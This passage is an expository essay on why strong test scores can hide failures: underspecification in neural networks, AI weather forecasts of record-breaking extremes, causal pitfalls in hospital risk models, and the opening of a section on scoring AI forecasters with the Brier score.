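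More recent work suggests that better design helps but doesn't solve the problem. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, fine-tuned several orbit networks on 25 force measurements per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted forces on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is unrelated. A plain network that predicted tokens scored 0.34. The best of the nine designs scored 0.54. It used positions relative to the star and had extra training on how its representation of a planet should change over time, but it did not make the best orbit forecasts.

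### Underspecification

The orbit networks are an example of underspecification, a common problem in machine learning in which many different models pass the same test equally well but behave differently elsewhere. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman wrote about how often very different models perform about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), by a large team mostly at Google, made underspecification a practical concern.

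One example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early growth of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.4 with D = 5 equally well. But about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 15 per cent in the second. They found pairs of settings that fitted the early data identically and differed at the peak by orders of magnitude.

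For larger models, they trained many copies in the same way on the same data, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They confirmed that the copies did about equally well on ordinary held-out data, then ran stress tests, which check how a model behaves in conditions that matter in practice but are missing from the ordinary test.

One experiment used 50 trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, that differed only in their random seed. On the usual test images, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the usual images did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. Copies of a medical system that looks for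 eye disease in photographs of the retina also varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a mismatch between the training data and the conditions in which people use the model. As an example of a mismatch, they cite a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did help to predict cancer in the training data, so any model that scored as well as possible had to use them, and every copy would have the same fault when the marks were missing. With underspecification, some copies may be sound, but the ordinary test cannot show which ones. Removing the reliance on ink lowers the model's accuracy somewhat on the original test, whereas choosing a sound copy over an unsound one need not.

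The sign of underspecification is the spread between copies that had seemed interchangeable. The average drop from 75.9 to 19.7 per cent is not in itself a sign, since pixelated images are harder for every copy. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately trained networks to differ from one another. Three of these networks gave the same answers to most questions about a set of pictures while relying on different parts of the image.

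Liu's two orbit networks fit the definition only loosely, because the researchers changed the design and the networks were not equally accurate. But the underlying problem is the same. In a blog post about the work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that many internal models can do equally well when a network has only one task. He suggests training on more varied tasks, because a network can predict a single planet's orbit by continuing an ellipse, but that method fails for chaotic motion.

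More data of the same kind may not help at all. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) shows this with two imaginary laws. In one, the pull towards a centre weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does, and in the other it grows in proportion to the distance, as a spring's does. If both pulls have strength 1 at distance 1, an object that starts there at the right speed follows the same circle under either law, so no one could tell from even a perfect recording of its motion which law applies.

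Releasing the object from rest at distance 2 distinguishes the two laws, because the first now gives a pull of 1/4 and the second a pull of 2. After 0.4 units of time, the predicted positions differ by about 0.14. If the measurements have a standard error of 0.1, a single reading exactly where one law predicts gives a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6 in favour of that law. If the readings from ten releases averaged that same value, the ratio would be about 13,000. Observations of the circular orbit would give a ratio of 1 however long the recording lasted.

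## AI weather forecasts on record-breaking extremes

A weather service runs a prospective test every day, because it issues its forecasts before the weather arrives. Few methods have been tested so often. Forecasts matter most when the weather is extreme, but most days are ordinary, so a service's overall record mostly reflects how well it forecasts ordinary weather.

### How AI models came to lead on average scores

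Traditional weather models use equations from physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, whereas AI models learn from past weather how it changes. Most AI models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Given the state of the atmosphere at one moment, the network predicts its state some hours later. To forecast ten days ahead, it repeatedly uses its last prediction as input, as the orbit networks did.

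Forecasters often score a model by its root mean square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²)

The average covers every place and time in the test. The AI models GraphCast (from Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (from Huawei) and FuXi (from a team in Shanghai) did well on such scores in 2023. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose physics-based forecasts are widely regarded as the best, began issuing its own AI forecasts in February 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), the AI system's errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics-based system's for most variables in forecasts several days ahead.

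These scores depend partly on physics-based models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that AI models get their training data and starting conditions from physics-based systems, and would get worse if those systems did.

### The 2025 study of records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested the 2023 models on weather more extreme than any in the historical data for the same place and month. They divided the land outside Antarctica into grid cells about a quarter of a degree wide. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything beyond those values in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record, so a mild January day in Siberia could be a heat record. In 2020 there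 were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many neighbouring cells broke records in the same event.

The study compared the three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in forecasts for the next few days.

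The AI forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. They also predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if the forecasts were capped near that record.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) later revisited the comparison on a coarser grid and tabulated the errors. The figures below are RMSEs for two-day forecasts in 2020. Like the original study, the paper scores the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, which is its estimate of the weather at the moment each forecast starts.

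| | All temperatures (°C) | Heat records (°C) | Cold records (°C) | All winds (m/s) | Wind records (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 0.98 | 1.42 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.08 | 1.48 | 2.26 | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| FuXi | 1.02 | 1.42 | 1.91 | 0.57 | 1.50 |

The four models perform similarly across all weather, but on heat records the AI models' errors are more than 60 per cent larger than those of HRES.

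### Why the average hides the records

The published version of the study, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), reports 244,450 grid cells. With two readings a day, that makes about 179 million cases in 2020, and the heat records were about 0.09 per cent of them.

Suppose that extremes are 0.1 per cent of cases, and that a model's error is 1 degree on ordinary weather and 10 degrees on extremes. Its mean error is

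0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 1.009 degrees

The tenfold error on extremes raises the average error by only 0.9 per cent. RMSE gives large errors more weight, but rises by only about 5 per cent. A model with an error of 1.1 degrees in all weather would score worse than this one on both measures, although it would be far more accurate on record-breaking days.

The usual test scores a model on all the weather in the test period, with each kind counted as often as it occurs. A good score supports the claim that the model forecasts that mixture well. It is very little evidence of how well the model forecasts records, because a model that did badly on every record could get nearly the same score.

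Averages over many storms can also hide poor forecasts of rare ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted tropical cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall, but worse for the few cyclones that turned suddenly.

### Removing the strongest storms from training

An AI weather model might do badly on extremes because its training data contained too few of them. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this explanation by controlling the data used to train FourCastNet, one such model. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it is missing from the historical record.

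The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. They trained one version of FourCastNet on all the ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, which took out nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. This removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a third version with a quarter removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting values and tested all the resulting models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

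One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023. The researchers made 255 forecasts with each version, starting from slightly different estimates of the weather. When the training data included strong storms, almost all the forecasts showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, the study's threshold for Category 5, though about a day late. When it didn't, every forecast showed the hurricane weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with the pressure above 980 hPa for all five days, which would have led people to prepare for a moderate Category 3 storm.

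The results were similar across all 20 storms. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in the reduced training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. The version trained with data removed at random did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

All three versions did about equally well on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones. The researchers had in effect built a model that could not forecast Category 5 storms, and it passed the usual test as easily as the others. This result resembles underspecification, except that these models differed in their training data as well as their random starting values.

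Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin than the version trained without any strong tropical storms. They predicted that every storm tested would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the full model.

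FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another. The version that failed had also trained on many deep lows outside the tropics, so examples of low pressure alone were not enough. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones get it from heat released when water vapour condenses.

The experiment covers one type of event and one early model. A rainfall model did better in a similar test. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey, and the model still generated storms more extreme than any it was trained on. But it received the first hours of each storm's rain and an instruction to continue them as an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model must predict an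 extreme without that instruction.

### Why a perfect forecast can look too mild

The strongest criticism of the study by Zhang and colleagues is that models like GraphCast are trained to minimise squared error, and the single-value forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose tomorrow's possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. On the 16 per cent of such days that break the record, the temperature averages about 41°C, so this forecast is on average 3 degrees too cool. On days above 42°C, it is on average 4.7 degrees too cool. The shortfall grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast has no upper limit.

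HRES is a single run of a physics-based model, so it does not average over outcomes in this way. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that choosing days by their extreme outcomes favours a single-run forecast, and that comparing a single run with an average is not like for like.

The ranking on heat records also depends on the reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues scored all the two-day forecasts against ERA5, HRES had an error of 2.27 degrees, worse than any of the AI models. When they scored them all against ECMWF's analysis, HRES was best. On wind records, HRES had the smallest error against either reference.

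Zhang and colleagues anticipated some of these objections and also scored GraphCast's operational version against ECMWF's analysis. HRES still did better on the records. But according to the published study, this version had been trained further on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year 2020. Its errors on those records therefore cannot come only from a failure to go beyond the training data, and averaging probably explains part of them.

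Averaging cannot explain the results for Hurricane Lee, because all the versions of FourCastNet were trained with the same objective, and those with strong storms in their training data did forecast a Category 5 storm. The removal experiment is therefore better evidence that the model failed to extrapolate, or predict correctly beyond the range of its training data, even though only one model was tested.

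### Newer models and better-aimed tests

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible outcomes. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. In October 2026, two teams reported tests of how well ensembles had predicted the records of 2022.

Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one on heat records. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on the lead time. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but the AI models still scored better on measures that also penalise false alarms. The AI models also did better when compared with measurements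 from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. They missed 50 to 52 per cent of station records entirely, while the physics-based ensemble missed 62 to 63 per cent.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles with a score that counts only the part of each forecast beyond the old record. The score includes days without a record, so a model cannot gain by constantly predicting extremes. Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and 34 to 41 per cent better on cold. On wind, three scored 16 to 19 per cent better and the fourth, a small version of a larger model, scored 29 per cent worse.

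About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement in this score for heat came from days when no record fell, because it assigned lower probabilities to records that did not happen. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but reducing them is different from predicting the records that do occur.

These results refute the general claim that AI models are worse than physics-based ones at forecasting records, but they do not show that the models can extrapolate to conditions found nowhere in their training data. A temperature that breaks a record in London may be common in Madrid, and the ocean-basin experiment suggests that a model can use what it learned in one place to forecast the weather in another.

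In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that WeatherNext 2 (research name FGN) predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. However, the peak winds it predicted were too weak.

A specialised model, WeatherNext Cyclones, reduces that problem by also training on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) retrained it for each test year on data up to the end of the previous year. For 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as those from a leading specialised physics-based model issued at least a day closer to the event. Retraining adds recent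 extremes to the training data, but a future storm may still be stronger than any in that data.

### Ordinary days and dangerous ones

Most people who check a forecast are planning for an ordinary day, so the average score is a fair test for them. An AI model whose errors are 10 per cent smaller on such days gives them better forecasts, regardless of how it performs in a once-in-a-century heatwave.

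If a bad forecast does a thousand times as much harm on a record-breaking day, and such days are 0.1 per cent of the total, they account for about half the expected harm from bad forecasts. An emergency service in that position should give roughly as much weight to a model's results on those days as to its results on all others. In Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Erich Fischer, a co-author of the 2025 study, calls its findings a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. The newer results weaken the case against AI forecasts of heat, but there is still good reason to run both AI and physics-based models for severe wind and the strongest cyclones.

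## Accurate hospital risk models and their causal claims

A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, but a forecast about a patient can change the patient's treatment and therefore the outcome. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, take this contrast from the historian Yuval Noah Harari and apply it to hospital risk models. Many of these models predict well for patients they have never seen. But a doctor who acts on the prediction usually also needs to know what would happen under a different treatment. A test on withheld outcomes can leave that causal claim unchecked.

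### Why asthma seemed to protect people from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One of its methods produced rules that people could read, including the problematic rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

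Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the care was very effective. Caruana (2017) later added that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20 per cent would die without it, while 11 per cent of other patients die. A model that puts the risk for asthma patients at 5 per cent is accurate for the patients in the records. But if a hospital sent asthma patients home because their predicted risk was lower than other patients', their death rate would rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

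The project's most accurate models were neural networks. Researchers often score such models by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86, while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors, scored 0.77.

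The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it. The researchers also knew ways to remove the asthma pattern from the network, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody knew about. For example, because doctors treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

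Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843, but it too associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains those patterns as well.

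The holdout could not expose the problem, because the asthma patients in it had received the same intensive care as those in the training data. Deleting the asthma rule would probably have lowered the model's score slightly, so someone choosing models by score would have kept the rule. People on the project found the problem because they read the rule and knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

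### Two worlds with the same data

In the asthma case, a treatment lay between the risk factor and the outcome. Predictions can also mislead because of a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes one look like a cause of the other. No holdout can rule this out, as a small example proves.

Let X be 1 if a person takes a certain vitamin pill and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the person is healthy a year later and 0 if not. In each of two imaginary worlds, X is 1 with probability 0.5, and Y is 1 with probability 0.8 among people who take the pill and 0.2 among those who don't.

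In the first world, the pill causes the difference in health. In the second, the pill does nothing, and unrecorded wealth determines both whether people take it and their chance of being healthy. Wealthy people always take the pill and have a 0.8 chance of being healthy, while other people never take it and have a 0.2 chance. The table shows the expected results for 100 people in each world.

| | Pill works | Wealth explains both |
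|---|---|---|
| Take the pill, healthy | 40 | 40 |
| Take the pill, not healthy | 10 | 10 |
| No pill, healthy | 10 | 10 |
| No pill, not healthy | 40 | 40 |
| Healthy if everyone had to take the pill | 80 | 50 |

The last row differs because making everyone take the pill does not make anyone wealthy. Half the people still have a 0.8 chance of good health and half still have a 0.2 chance, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

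A passive test, which only observes what people do, draws its cases from the first four rows. Those rows are the same in both worlds, so any data set is equally probable in both, and any score calculated from it has the same chance of being high. The likelihood ratio for "the pill works" is therefore exactly 1, however many people the test includes and whether their outcomes are in a holdout or in the future.

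An experiment quickly distinguishes the worlds. If researchers give the pill to 20 people chosen at random and 16 of them are healthy a year later, the likelihood ratio is (0.8/0.5)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.5)⁴, or about 47, in favour of the world where the pill works.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that this problem is general. They build on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels:

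1. Seeing: how likely is recovery among people who took the drug?
2. Doing: how likely would recovery be if we gave people the drug?
3. Imagining: would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?

The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every system of causes, complete knowledge at one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a system picked at random, using any smooth distribution over the possible systems, has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the levels of seeing and doing, because for any system there is another that produces identical observations but responds differently to some intervention.

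An effect estimated from observational data can even be in the wrong direction. In an invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients who took a drug were 43 percentage points more likely to survive than those who did not. But 25 per cent of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. The drug harmed patients on average, and those who took it survived more often because physicians had chosen well which patients to give it to.

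An experiment has similar limits. Suppose half the patients given a drug in a trial survive, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, which would produce the same figures. The trial therefore cannot show whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it is still possible to learn about causes from observation. The theorem requires that observations be combined with something else, such as knowledge of which variables can affect which. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those for finding associations.

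### Predictions that make themselves true

Once doctors use a model, its predictions can change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients this way while its AUC goes up.

They imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts short survival for them and the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients had benefited most from it.

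Suppose the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. With treatment, 40 per cent of the fast-growing group and 60 per cent of the slow-growing group survive for six months. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20 per cent.

| | Everyone treated | Fast group untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
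| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Deaths | 100 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With only two risk levels, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of patients who died who had fast-growing ones. Before the change, both shares are 60/100, so the AUC is 0.60. After the change, 20 more patients have died and the shares are 60/80 and 80/120. The AUC rises to 0.71, which means the model is better at telling who will survive despite the additional deaths.

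The formal result covers a simple setting with two groups of patients whose sizes stay the same. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and they now treat only the group with the better predicted survival. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if the treatment does not reduce survival in either group, the AUC cannot fall when doctors start using the model. They also prove that the change does harm if it withdraws treatment from a group that was benefiting. The tumour example meets both conditions. Neither proof depends on how accurate the model was beforehand.

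A rise in AUC can accompany benefit or harm, depending on what doctors did before. If the centre had previously treated nobody, giving radiotherapy to the group with the better outlook could only help that group, and the AUC would still rise.

A useful model can also appear to fail. Balcarcel and colleagues describe one that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection. Doctors who see a high risk give fluids and hydrocortisone, and if these work, the predicted drop doesn't happen. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have the drop without treatment, which gives the model an AUC of 0.70. If treatment lowers the high-risk number to 10, the AUC falls to 0.50, no better than chance, even though acting on the model's predictions prevented the drop in 30 patients.

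Researchers also check calibration, or whether predicted probabilities match what happens. Among patients given a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent should survive. The model in the tumour example would fail this check, because only 20 per cent of the fast group survived, but so would the model in the sepsis example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either it changed no treatment decisions or it changed them only for patients whom the treatment did not affect.

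A common response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent patients, which can make things worse. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure has a 9 per cent chance of survival, and the hospital does not offer ECMO when the predicted chance is below 10 per cent. Such patients go without it and die. After it is retrained on these deaths, the model predicts a 0 per cent chance of survival for such patients.

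The tumour and ECMO cases are hypothetical, and the proofs cover only one patient characteristic with two values. They show that harmful models can pass this kind of test, but not how often hospitals use such models. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some of these cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

### Randomised trials of models in use

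The best way to check whether a model helps patients is to decide at random who uses it. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers randomly assign whole wards, hospitals or groups of clinicians either to use the model or to carry on as before, and compare how their patients fare. Random assignment breaks the link between getting the model and anything else that affects survival, such as wealth or severity of illness.

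In the tumour example, 50 per cent of patients would survive at centres without the model and 40 per cent at centres with it. The trial would measure this harm directly, whatever happened to the AUC, but it would have to be large. With 200 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, so the 10-point difference, or 20 lives, would be barely distinguishable from chance. Randomising whole centres usually makes the estimate even less precise, because patients at the same centre tend to have similar outcomes.

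In *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 randomised trials of systems that monitor patients for deterioration. For systems that use a predictive model, they estimated the odds of death at 1.22 times the odds under ordinary care, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.61 to 2.31. That range includes both a large benefit and a large harm, and they rate their confidence in the estimate as very low. The trials therefore leave open whether predictive models save lives, and hospitals that bought them for their accuracy cannot cite these results as evidence that they do.

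Models can fail to help for ordinary reasons. Yin and colleagues mention that some alerts come after clinicians have already noticed the problem, and that in some hospitals nobody is clearly responsible for responding.

There is better evidence that alerts speed up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, describes a cluster-randomised trial of sepsis alerts in a Thai hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.93, and the alerts raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 per cent. Another randomised study tested an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The two sepsis studies in the review that reported effects on deaths were not randomised.

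The choice of outcome also matters. An unplanned move to intensive care can mean that staff noticed a problem early, even though it sounds like a failure. Yin and colleagues note that in the CONCERN trial, such moves became more common while the risk of death fell.

Clinicians can also undo the randomisation. In the CoMET trial, only some beds had a display of the patient's predicted risk, and staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker to those beds. A simple comparison of the beds would then make the displays look worse than they were.

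Even a perfect trial of a model tests only whether using it changes outcomes. If pneumonia patients did better at hospitals that used a risk model, that would not show that asthma protects people. Testing whether asthma patients need intensive care would mean withholding it from some of them at random, and Caruana and colleagues regard such experiments as usually unethical.

### Evidence without random assignment

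*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026) shows how hard it is to manage without randomisation. The study followed 35,627 hospital admissions, of which 2,906 set off an alert for a high risk of cardiac arrest. Clinicians could decide whether to respond, and in 1,409 cases they reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours. The researchers compared these patients with the rest. About 15 patients in the first group (1.06 per cent) had a cardiac arrest, compared with about 31 in the second (2.07 per cent).

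The alerts may have prevented some arrests. But clinicians' behaviour determined which group each patient was in, and a ward with enough staff to answer alerts probably gives better care in other ways too. A patient could also end up in the comparison group simply because their heart stopped before anyone had reviewed the alert.

The researchers adjusted for differences they had recorded, and estimated that patients whose alerts got a response had 0.54 times the risk of cardiac arrest, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.88. Such an adjustment assumes that no unrecorded difference matters, and competent analysts can disagree about what to adjust for. A sensitivity analysis asks how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the result. One common measure is the E-value:

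E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

For a risk ratio below 1, R is 1 divided by that ratio, so here R is 1/0.54 = 1.85 and E is about 3.1. To explain away the whole estimate, an unrecorded factor would need a risk ratio of at least about 3.1 with both the clinicians' response and cardiac arrest, after accounting for everything the researchers adjusted for. If one of those links were weaker, the other would have to be stronger than 3.1. The end of the interval nearest to no effect is 0.88, which gives an E of only about 1.5. Differences in staffing could plausibly be that strong, so the study is weak evidence that the alerts work. The E-value does not cover the timing problem, which would need a separate correction.

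Natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the patient's prospects decides who gets a treatment, are often more convincing. Suppose a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is 30 per cent or more. Patients at 29.9 and 30.1 per cent are nearly alike, so a sudden jump in survival at the cut-off is good evidence that the treatment works, at least for patients whose risk is near 30 per cent. The comparison fails if staff adjust scores to move particular patients above the cut-off, or if the same cut-off triggers some other kind of care.

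Hospitals may also start using a model at different times. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) uses such a staggered introduction in South Korea. Researchers can then compare hospitals that already have the system with those still waiting for it. They have to assume that the hospitals would have changed in similar ways without it, which is doubtful if the best-run hospitals start first.

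Assigning the starting dates at random removes that doubt. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is the plan for a trial of this type. Every group in such a trial eventually gets the system, so hospitals that do not want to go without it are more likely to accept the trial.

### When prediction is enough

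Many uses of a prediction need no causal claim. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the pneumonia model suits health insurers as it is, including its rule that asthma lowers risk, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer estimating next year's costs needs to know how many patients will die under the care hospitals actually give. If intensive care keeps asthma patients alive, their low predicted risk is correct, and raising it would make the estimate worse.

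Balcarcel and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They say a model used only to estimate the probability of an event may not need causal inference, but that feedback can arise once the model influences treatment, even indirectly. An accurate forecast is enough for a hospital deciding how many beds to staff next week.

A prediction is enough when acting on it does not change whatever produces the outcome, including the treatment patients already get. Leaving the risk factor itself unchanged is not sufficient. In the asthma case, nobody proposed to change who had asthma, and the danger came from changing the care that had made the prediction true.

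The insurer also makes a causal claim if it uses the low death rate of asthma patients as a reason to stop paying for their intensive care. It assumes that they would survive without that care, and the model's accuracy is no evidence for that.

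## What a good forecasting record shows about an AI forecaster

A hospital risk model makes the same kind of prediction for thousands of similar patients. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also forecast events such as elections, wars and changes in interest rates. Each event happens only once, so researchers judge an AI forecaster on its record over many different questions. By late 2026 the best AI forecasters had records about as good as those of expert humans. Such a record is strong evidence about the quality of a forecaster's probabilities, but much weaker evidence about how it arrived at them.

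### Dated questions and the Brier score

The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of the main tests, ForecastBench, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?* Every two weeks, forecasters receive 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. A program generates half of them, the dataset questions, from sources such as price series and conflict statistics. One from September 2025 asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a swimming world record a month later. The other half, the market questions, come from websites where people forecast events or bet on them. One asked whether the United States would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 1 January 2026.

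Each question has a date by which someone can check the answer, which forecasters call resolving the question. The forecaster gives a probability beforehand, and the organisers score it afterwards. The usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability of "yes", and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question.

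The Brier score is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best average by stating the probability they really believe. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, illustrate this with an event that has a 0.6 chance of happening. Alice forecasts 0.6 and Bob forecasts 1. Both think "yes" is more likely, so counting right answers cannot separate them. Alice's expected Brier score is

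0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

and Bob's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which is much worse.

### How AI compares with expert forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of ten professionals. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the score of a team of the ten best bots in each tournament. A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

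| Tournament | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
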